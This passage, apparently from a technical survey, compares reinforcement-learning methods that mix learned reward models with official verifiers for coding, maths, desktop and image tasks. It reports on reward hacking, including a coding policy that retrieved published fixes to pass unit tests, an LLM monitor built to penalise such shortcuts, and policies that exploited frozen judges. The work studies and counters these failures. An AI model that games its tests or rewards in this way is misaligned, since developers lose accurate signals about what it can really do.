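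where $\hat\eta^2$ is the recent average squared difference between corrected and official scores, and $\hat\eta^2_{\text{cal}}$ is the same quantity at the end of a warm-up period. If the error has not changed since then, $\rho$ is 2. With one anchor group and seven predicted ones, the anchor group then carries 2/9, or 22 per cent, of the total weight. If the error rises by half, $\rho$ becomes 2.5 and the share rises to 2.5/9.5, or 26 per cent.

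The team argues that when scores are unpredictable, the anchor groups dominate the weighting and training becomes more like ordinary GRPO. The implemented rule does this only slightly. It compares the world model's current error with its error after the warm-up, so a model that was poor from the start still gives a $\rho$ of 2. The trainer also caps $\rho$ at 4, which limits a single anchor group to 4/11, or 36 per cent, of the weight.

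The team measures the error relative to the spread of official scores within a group. In one run, this ratio was 0.96 after warm-up. If "spread" means variance, the corrected predictions were off by nearly as much as the official scores within a group differed from one another. Part of that error may have been the same for every script in the group, which would make it harmless. The paper doesn't report how often the world model ranked two scripts correctly, so it can't show how accurate a predictor has to be for the method to work.

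### Why more training doesn't remove bias

Suppose script A has an official score of 0.66 and a predicted score of 0.60, while script B has an official score of 0.63 and a predicted score of 0.65. A policy trained only on predictions will learn to write B, and longer training will only make B more likely.

Yang and colleagues prove a general bound for training on predictions alone. Let $J$ be the policy's average official score, $J^\star$ the highest achievable value, and $\Delta_0$ the gap between them at the start. After $T$ steps of size $\gamma$,

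$$J^\star - \mathbb{E}[J(\theta_T)] \le \Big(1-\frac{\gamma\mu}{4}\Big)^{T}\Delta_0 + \frac{32M^2}{\mu}B^2 + \frac{4L\gamma}{\mu}V_{\text{WM}}$$

The first term shrinks as training continues. The second depends on $B$, the largest bias of any rollout, and taking more steps or smaller ones doesn't reduce it. The third comes from $V_{\text{WM}}$, the variance of an update based on predicted scores, and shrinks with smaller steps. $L$ describes how smooth the problem is, $\mu$ how steep it is, and $M$ how strongly one rollout can move the policy.

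With anchor groups and both corrections, the bound becomes

$$J^\star - \mathbb{E}[J(\theta_T)] \le \Big(1-\frac{\gamma\mu}{4}\Big)^{T}\Delta_0 + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{M^2B^2}{1+T/T_0}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{\gamma V_{\text{WM}}}{1+V_{\text{WM}}/V_E}\right)$$

Here $V_E$ is the variance with official scores, $T_0$ reflects how quickly the map improves, and the $O$ symbols omit constants and, in the bias term, logarithms. The bias term now shrinks with training, to about half its initial value at $T = T_0$ and about a tenth at $T = 9T_0$.

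These results need strong assumptions. One is that the average score rises steeply whenever the policy is far from the best possible result, which rules out plateaus like the one the Stanford policy got stuck on. The second bound also assumes that the bias depends only on a script's official score and never reverses the order of two scores. Exploitation violates this assumption because the world model overrates scripts with a particular feature but not others with the same official score. Every level of official score also has to keep appearing in the anchor groups.

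The proof also treats the bias as fixed, so old pairs remain useful. If the bias changes with the policy, old pairs slow the correction, because the map is fitted to all the pairs collected so far. After 2,000 pairs, another 64 make up only about 3 per cent of the data.

### Lower cost and higher scores

The team tested the policies on 14 competitions from MLE-Dojo, a collection of Kaggle tasks, and on 60 tasks from DSBench, a data-science benchmark. None of these were training tasks. The scores in the table are average leaderboard percentiles.

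| Reward during training | 4B: GPU-hours | 4B: MLE-Dojo | 4B: DSBench | 9B: GPU-hours | 9B: MLE-Dojo | 9B: DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 | 17.1 | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Official scores only | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Both, uncorrected | not reported | 13.5 | 25.3 | not reported | 16.8 | 29.5 |
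| Both, noise weighting only | not reported | 14.9 | 26.2 | not reported | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| Both, bias correction only | not reported | 15.7 | 28.1 | not reported | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| World Model RL | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Official scoring used 3.1 times as much computing as World Model RL for the smaller policy and 3.4 times as much for the larger one. The difference was this large because running scripts took most of the computing. Replacing all official scores with predictions cut GPU-hours by about 70 per cent, so official scoring must have taken at least that share, well above the earlier estimates for the Stanford project.

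The anchor groups added only 17 GPU-hours for the smaller policy and 19 for the larger one, less than 3 per cent of the hours that predictions had saved. A tenth of the groups should have taken about a tenth of those hours. They took less, possibly because the trainer ran only the final script of each anchor rollout, whereas official-only training ran up to four scripts per rollout. Running one script instead of four for a tenth of the groups would take about 2.5 per cent of the hours, close to the observed figures.

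The uncorrected mixture is the most informative comparison for alternating schedules. It used the same official and predicted scores in the same proportions as World Model RL, yet it did worse than official-only training in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.0 points. The small share of official scores was not enough to make up for the errors in the predicted ones. Adding only the bias correction raised results by 2.2 to 2.8 points, enough to beat official-only training in every comparison. Adding only the noise weighting raised them by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

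It is less clear why World Model RL did better than training on official scores alone. Under the team's theory, official scores have no bias or extra noise, so eight officially scored groups should give a better update than one official group and seven predicted ones. Predictions may help when every script in a group fails, because the official scores are then all equal and provide no signal, but the team did not test this explanation. The advantage over official-only training was between 1.2 and 3.1 points, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so chance could account for some of it. The evidence that the method preserved performance with far fewer official scores is stronger than the evidence that it improved performance.

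The team also applied the method to a simulated robot arm. A separate model, Robometer, estimated the robot's progress from eight frames of each attempt, and the simulator determined whether the attempt had succeeded. The success rate was 37.4 per cent before reinforcement learning, 38.3 after training on success alone, 39.2 after training on Robometer's estimates alone, and 41.2 with the combined method. These results support combining the two signals, but they are not evidence that doing so saves computation, because Robometer can score an attempt only after the simulator has run it.

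### What this means for reward-model phases

A reward-model phase without official scores produces no new pairs, so the trainer can't refit a correction or measure whether the predictions are getting worse as the policy changes.

Very short phases would probably resemble the uncorrected mixture. When updates are small, training on one official group and seven predicted groups changes the policy in much the same way whether the groups share a step or come one after another. The result above is therefore a reason not to switch to raw predictions for even a few steps at a time. It does not apply directly to RM-GRPO, which would retrain its reward model before every phase. Retraining can also change how the model ranks scripts, which World Model RL's map can't do.

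The advantage of having anchor groups in every step grows with the length of the phases. With the Stanford batch size of 128 rollouts, a ten-step cycle with one official step would produce 128 pairs, all from the start of the cycle. World Model RL collects 64 pairs over eight steps before it refits, so its map can also be several steps out of date, and its advantage over such a short cycle is modest. A phase of 100 steps would leave the reward model unchecked for more than ten times as long as the interval between World Model RL's refits.

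A trainer could combine the two approaches by keeping one anchor group in every step of a reward-model phase. In World Model RL, anchor groups added only about 6 per cent to the cost of training on predictions. No published experiment appears to have compared anchor groups with alternating phases using the same policy, tasks and number of official scores.

### Learned scores that cannot overrule the verifier

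When official scoring takes little compute, a trainer can score every rollout officially and use a reward model only to distinguish between rollouts with the same official score. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics with a method called HERO. A rule-based checker marks each answer right or wrong. The trainer then rescales the reward model's scores separately among the right and wrong answers in a group. With the paper's usual setting for easily checked problems, right answers get between 0.95 and 1.05 and wrong ones between −0.05 and 0.05.

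Suppose two right answers have raw scores of 2 and 5, and two wrong ones have 4 and 1. The right answers get rewards of 0.95 and 1.05, and the wrong ones get 0.05 and −0.05. The wrong answer with a raw score of 4 can't get a higher reward than the right answer with a raw score of 2. SWE-RM's combined reward also kept wrong software repairs from scoring above right ones.

On four maths benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 62.0 per cent with HERO, 58.3 with the checker alone and 56.4 with the reward model alone. A weighted sum of the two rewards scored 55.9 to 58.7, depending on the weights. As in World Model RL, summing the two signals brought little or no benefit over the official signal alone.

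The narrow bands protect the policy less when every answer in a group is wrong. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, differences of a few hundredths become full-sized advantages, and the reward model alone determines the update. HERO also multiplies each group's rewards by a weight between 0.4 and 3, to emphasize groups where the reward model's scores vary widely. The same division would cancel this weight. Tao and colleagues report that the weighting raised the average from 60.8 to 62.0, but they do not say whether their trainer divides by the standard deviation. If it does, the gain must have another cause, such as chance.

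The checker matters because the reward can rise while accuracy falls. In their tests with the reward model alone, the average reward on problems that are hard to check rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps. But accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75 per cent at step 50 to below 20 per cent at step 100, and to nearly zero by step 150.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts the learned score further, using it only when every answer in a group is wrong and the official verifier therefore provides no signal. This is common on hard problems. Before training, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6 per cent of problems in the MATH dataset. The learned score comes from a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step separately. The trainer gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, then compares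 these sums across the group.

Without this gate, the process reward model scored every group, and accuracy on the AMC maths competition fell from VeriGate's 27.7 per cent to 7.2 per cent. Another version, which multiplied the step scores into one score for the whole answer, reached 25.3 per cent with the gate and 3.6 per cent without it. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 problems, which would mean the two gated versions differ by only two problems. When the trainer used the learned score therefore mattered much more than how. For a policy with seven billion parameters, the gains over ordinary GRPO were small on most tests.

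Summing later scores can give steps different advantages even when the reward model rates them equally. If two answers each have three steps that all score 0.5, the sums are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first steps an advantage of +1.22 and the last steps −1.22. Longer answers can also have larger sums. The gate limits how often such distortions affect the policy, but nothing else corrects them in groups where all the answers are wrong.

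HERO and VeriGate need an official score for every rollout, so neither would save time in a Kaggle competition. VeriGate's gate would also need rethinking, because rollouts there can get equal official scores when their scripts are nearly identical, as happened at Stanford, as well as when they all fail.

### What a small number of audits can correct

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies the opposite arrangement, in which a verifier that is easy to run scores every rollout and more reliable checks, called audits, cover some of them. This is close to World Model RL, with the verifier corresponding to the world model and the audits to the official scores. The verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones.

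They prove that no record of training can reveal these accepted errors without outside information about correctness. Two tasks could have the same verifier, with every accepted answer correct in one task and some wrong in the other. The policy would get the same rewards and learn in the same way in both, so even complete logs would look alike. A method that uses only these logs also can't guarantee a reduction in wrong answers without sometimes reducing correct ones, because the logs would be the same if the correct and wrong accepted answers were swapped.

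During a reward-model phase, rewards and training statistics alone therefore can't establish that the policy is still improving. The result is about guarantees, so a developer who knows the task may still recognize an obvious exploit, but detecting exploitation reliably requires some official scores.

Their proposed remedy uses audits to estimate the direction in which the policy would produce more accepted errors, and then moves the policy the other way. This could also reduce correct answers, because the same parameters produce both. The trainer therefore first removes the part of the correction that would change the verifier's overall acceptance rate. If $g$ is the direction that raises acceptance fastest and $h$ the direction that raises accepted errors fastest, the correction follows

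$$-\left(h - \frac{g^\top h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

Because this leaves total acceptance unchanged to first order, any fall in accepted errors must come with an equal rise in accepted correct answers. Moya and colleagues call this selective control.

One experiment trained a small language model to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table. The verifier checked only the last two of the 12 digits in the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with a correct ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct, down from 30.5 per cent at the start. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2 per cent were correct. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers instead reduced the average number of audits per run from 292.6 to 72.0, and 95.2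 per cent of answers were correct.

The projection helped mainly early on. When every accepted answer was audited, 85.0 per cent of answers were correct after five rounds with the projection and 65.6 per cent without it. By the end, the simpler correction without the projection had reached 98.4 per cent, so the audits seem to account for most of the benefit.

Auditing was easy here because copying the hint was the only planted trick and accepted errors made up 39 per cent of answers at the start. A new exploit in a competition script might first appear in one rollout in 100. A single anchor group of eight would probably miss it in any one step, while 25 such groups would have about an 87 per cent chance of including it. Even then, the trainer would have only one or two examples unless the exploit had become more common.

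## Cooper, VeriCUA and others: updating or freezing the reward model

World Model RL keeps its predictor frozen and corrects the scores afterwards. A trainer can instead retrain the reward model, either at every step or at intervals, as the Stanford design does between its frozen phases. In recent experiments, one frozen reward model ruined the policy, another kept working, and training accidentally changed a judge.

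### Cooper: an update at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on maths with GRPO and updated the reward model in the same step as the policy. The reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters. It takes a question, the known correct answer and the policy's response, and outputs the probability that the response is right.

The updates depend on a rule-based checker, Math-Verify, that is reliable in only one direction. In a test on labelled answers, it accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, but it missed 204 of the 549 correct ones. An acceptance is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, and Cooper uses it to build one training pair per question:

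1. The checker looks through the group of rollouts, and the trainer picks one that it accepts, at random, as the better response.
2. An assistant language model rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer.
3. The checker tests the rewritten response. If the checker accepts it, the assistant tries again.
4. The trainer updates the reward model on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss, or skips the question if it has no valid pair.

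The check in step 3 is much weaker than the one in step 1, because only 72 per cent of the answers that Math-Verify rejected in the test were wrong. So most of the confidence in the negative examples has to come from the assistant following its instructions.

For comparison, Hong and colleagues trained policies against a VerifyRM that they never updated. Around step 120, the fixed model's reward jumped to nearly 1, and the Qwen policy's accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 58 per cent to below 52, eventually ending at 29.7. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

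| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| VerifyRM, updated (Cooper) | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(These are averages of the five benchmark scores. For the fixed model on Qwen, the paper prints 38.9, which doesn't match the scores beside it.)

The collapse happened with both policies, even though VerifyRM did well on the usual test. It judged 89.4 per cent of benchmark answers correctly, compared with at most 84.4 per cent for the versions of xVerify that Hong and colleagues tested. Yet xVerify held up in Huang and colleagues' training run. The two runs used different policies and problems, but this is another case where a static test did little to predict collapse during training.

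Cooper scored only half a point higher than the rule-based checker, which could be chance. Updating the reward model mostly prevented damage that training on the checker alone would also have avoided.

It is also unclear why the updates worked. The negative examples are ordinary solutions with a wrong ending, which may not resemble the outputs that fooled the fixed model. VerifyRM's accuracy on the benchmark barely changed during training. Perhaps a reward model that keeps changing slightly never rewards one exploit long enough for the policy to learn it. Updating the model on old pairs, unrelated to the current policy, could test this.

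Cooper would save less official scoring in a Kaggle competition, because each pair would need one official score for the good script and another for the altered one. With groups of eight, that is at least a quarter of the scores needed to grade every script officially. But altered scripts could help when the policy's own scripts tie, as the Stanford examples did, because an assistant could create a pair with a real difference by removing a useful feature from a script.

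### Labels from other tasks

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a related idea for requests that no program can check. Its Kimi K2 model judged its own answers to open-ended tasks, such as research reports, against rubrics. Moonshot says it used on-policy rollouts from tasks with verifiable rewards to help keep this critic up to date. Labeling these rollouts takes almost no extra work, because the trainer has already scored them to train the policy.

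The assumption is that practice on maths and programming makes the critic better at judging a research report. It may well help with factual errors and faulty reasoning, but there is less reason to expect it to help with style. RM-GRPO does not rely on this assumption because its new labels come from the same task.

Updating also can't correct faulty labels. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes a system that trains a policy and a critic together, using one external reward model for both. It warns that if this reward is biased, the critic may learn the bias and pass it on to the policy.

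### The Qwen team's argument against fixed rewards

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy becomes more capable. The main evidence comes from coding agents that earn a reward when their bug fixes pass unit tests.

The team had already blocked some shortcuts by removing later project history, which could contain the real fix, and cutting off network access for tasks that didn't need it. A review of rollouts still found that the policy retrieved published solutions in 4.3 per cent of them. Those rollouts passed the tests 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent overall, so training on test results would tend to reinforce this behaviour.

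The team then added a monitor that reads the log of each rollout and reduces the reward when it finds a listed pattern, such as opening the web page that contains the original fix. After each training interval, the team samples rollouts from the current policy, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A language-model agent checks them for new shortcuts, and patterns that recur go on the list for the next interval.

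With the monitor, the share of attempts that passed using a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, on average across three versions of SWE-bench, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent. The total pass rate fell from 68.8 to 61.1 per cent, so the policy that cheated scored higher on the unit tests alone.

The same monitor supplied the penalty and measured the result, so a shortcut it didn't recognize would count as a clean pass. The experiment also compared using a monitor with a growing list to using no monitor. A run with the original list kept fixed would have shown how much the updates added.

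In this case the policy was exploiting the official verifier, so verifier phases would not have helped. The team also updated a list of forbidden behaviours rather than a learned reward model, and left regular updating of a learned evaluator to future work.

Its experiments on web pages suggest a different remedy, which is to give the judge better evidence. When a judge scored source code and screenshots, the policy learned to write longer and longer code. When the judge's score came from operating the page in a browser, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The comparison did not involve updating the judge during training.

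### VeriCUA: train the judge, then freeze it

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also gave their judge better evidence, and then froze the judge. Their policy operates desktop applications through the mouse and keyboard. The last screenshot often doesn't show whether the policy has finished the task. For example, a file may look right on the screen without having been saved.

The judge lists the conditions for success and marks each as met, violated or unresolved. If any are unresolved and none are violated, it can call a second frozen model, the probe, to inspect the live desktop. It can do this up to twice before giving a verdict.

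Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge on about 1,270 examples from a larger model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using the official outcomes from OSWorld, a benchmark whose programs check the state of the computer. A correct verdict received a reward of 1.0 without an inspection and 0.7 with one. A wrong verdict received −0.7 without an inspection and −0.3 with one, and failing to reach a verdict received −1.0.

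These numbers determine when an inspection is worthwhile. If the judge has a probability $p$ of being right without an inspection and $p'$ with one, inspecting earns more on average when

$$0.7p' - 0.3(1-p') > p - 0.7(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p' > 1.7p - 0.4$$

An inspection that would settle the question for certain is therefore worthwhile whenever $p$ is below about 82 per cent.

Training raised the judge's agreement with official outcomes on OSWorld from 73.7 to 82.0 per cent. Wang and colleagues then froze the judge and trained a four-billion-parameter policy against it with GRPO. The policy trained on 206 single-application tasks, and the team held out 74 multi-application tasks. The table shows how many tasks each policy solved at least once in four attempts, calculated from the reported percentages.

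| Reward during training | Training tasks (of 206) | Held-out tasks (of 74) | All (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 110 | 13 | 123 |
| ZeroGUI, which judges from screenshots | 112 | 15 | 127 |
| VeriCUA's judge before its own training | 113 | 15 | 128 |
| VeriCUA's trained judge | 115 | 17 | 132 |

The order is as hoped, but the difference between the trained and untrained judges is only four tasks. No policy was trained directly on the official outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance was lost by using the frozen judge instead.

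There was no sign of a collapse. Over all of the policy's training, the trained judge agreed with the official outcome on 81.4 per cent of rollouts and the untrained judge on 77.8 per cent. The trained judge's lead narrowed from 4.2 percentage points in the first half to 3.2 in the second.

Most of the trained judge's remaining errors were failed attempts that it accepted, which is a concern because a policy can learn to produce more of them. The judge's false-negative rate was 4.6 per cent, so rejected successes can account for at most 4.6 of the 18.6 points of disagreement.

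The conditions also favoured freezing. The judge was trained on rollouts from several models, including the policy's starting model, and apparently on the same 280 tasks. The policy improved only a little, so its rollouts may have stayed similar to the judge's training data, and a longer run would be a harder test of freezing.

### When training changes the judge by accident

A reward model can change even when nobody means to update it. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied image generators that can also interpret images, so the same model can serve as both policy and judge. The reward was how strongly the model favoured the answer "Yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt.

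Chen and Pan's trainer treated the reward as a fixed number, so it did not train the judge to be more generous. But the policy and the judge shared weights, so every change to the policy also changed the judge. To isolate the effect of sharing weights, they compared this judge with one that kept the original weights, using five training runs for each.

They tested both judges on 300 prompts, each with a good and a bad image chosen before training. The frozen judge's AUC stayed at 0.812, while the shared judge's fell to 0.630. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt asked for, the policy lost 9.4 points with the shared judge and 7.6 with the frozen one. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when the judge didn't change, because the policy had found images that the original judge overrated.

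Chen and Pan's first repair is a warm-up followed by a lock. If $\theta$ stands for the original shared weights and $\phi_k$ for the changes that training has made to them by step $k$, the judge uses

$$\psi_k = \begin{cases} \theta + \phi_k & k < 250 \\ \theta + \phi_{250} & k \ge 250 \end{cases}$$

The judge follows the policy through its early changes and then stays fixed while the policy continues to train.

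Chen and Pan report that this removed 89 per cent of the effect of sharing weights. They measured the effect by divergence, which is the rise in the judge's score minus the change in the score from three outside models, both in standard deviations. The median divergence was 6.24 with the shared judge and 2.31 with the frozen one. The 89 per cent is a share of the 3.93 gap between them, so a divergence of about 2.7 would remain, slightly more than with a judge frozen from the start.

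With the lock alone, the GenEval score still fell from 49.5 to 44.9 per cent, so the lock did not remove 89 per cent of the loss in quality.

A frozen judge also became less accurate about the policy's current images. Its rank correlation with the outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. Chen and Pan tried refreshing the judge every 2,000 steps on new images, using the judge's own verdicts as labels. Agreement recovered briefly after each refresh, but the peak fell from 0.50 after the first to 0.19 after the fourth. Refreshing on new rollouts is not enough if the labels come from the model that needs correcting. The Stanford refresh avoided this problem by using official scores.

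For the second repair, the outside models scored about one image in 16, mainly those on which the frozen judge and the one still being updated disagreed. Chen and Pan used these scores to correct the others. Unlike World Model RL's map, their correction depends on this disagreement as well as on the original score, so it can change the order of rollouts within a group. With both repairs and a self-score that combined several noisy versions of each image, GenEval rose to 60.2 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent when an outside judge scored every image.

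In RM-GRPO, the reward model should not change by accident as long as it has its own weights. Someone short of memory, as the Stanford student was, might let the policy and the reward model share one base model. That is safe if the base stays frozen and each has its own LoRA matrices, but not if policy training updates the base.

### The price of a fixed target

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the basic argument for freezing the reward model, which is that the policy then has a stationary objective. Freezing also makes a training run easier to interpret. If the reward model is frozen, a lasting rise in average reward on the same prompts means that the policy has changed. If the reward model is also being updated, the rise could come from either, and scores from before and after an update may have different zero points.

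A frozen model's test result also stays valid, whereas an updated model needs a new test because an update can make it worse. The Qwen team saw this when it revised the instructions for an agent that evaluates whole software projects. Over the first four versions, the agent's success at picking the best of several projects rose from 57.9 to 67.4 per cent. A fifth version with more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6 per cent.

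Testing every version would be expensive with a slow verifier. If a test uses all the pairs among $n$ officially scored scripts, with no ties, the standard error of the pair accuracy for a model with no skill is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2n+5}{18\,n(n-1)}}$$

With the 128 scripts of one Stanford step, this is about 3 points, enough to tell a useful model from guessing but not to detect a small decline. Testing a reward model updated at every step would take 128 official scores per step, as many as training without a reward model. Refreshing the model every ten steps would cut the number of scores needed for testing to a tenth of that, and refreshing it every 100 steps would cut it to a hundredth. The pairs used for retraining would need further official scores.

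Continuous updating is therefore practical mainly where labels are easy to obtain, as in Cooper's maths problems. Permanently freezing the reward model needs the fewest labels, but it works only if the policy does not learn to exploit the model's faults before the run ends, and VerifyRM lasted about 120 steps.

Periodically refreshing the reward model is a compromise between freezing it permanently and updating it continuously. The policy trains against a fixed, tested reward model during each frozen phase, and each refresh adapts the reward model to changes in the policy. None of these experiments compared the three approaches with the same number of official labels, so the best refresh interval has not been measured.

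A refresh should also be reversible. The trainer can score one batch of new scripts with the official verifier, keep it out of the retraining, and have both the old and the new reward model rank the scripts. If the new model's ranking matches the official scores no better than the old model's, the trainer can discard the new model.
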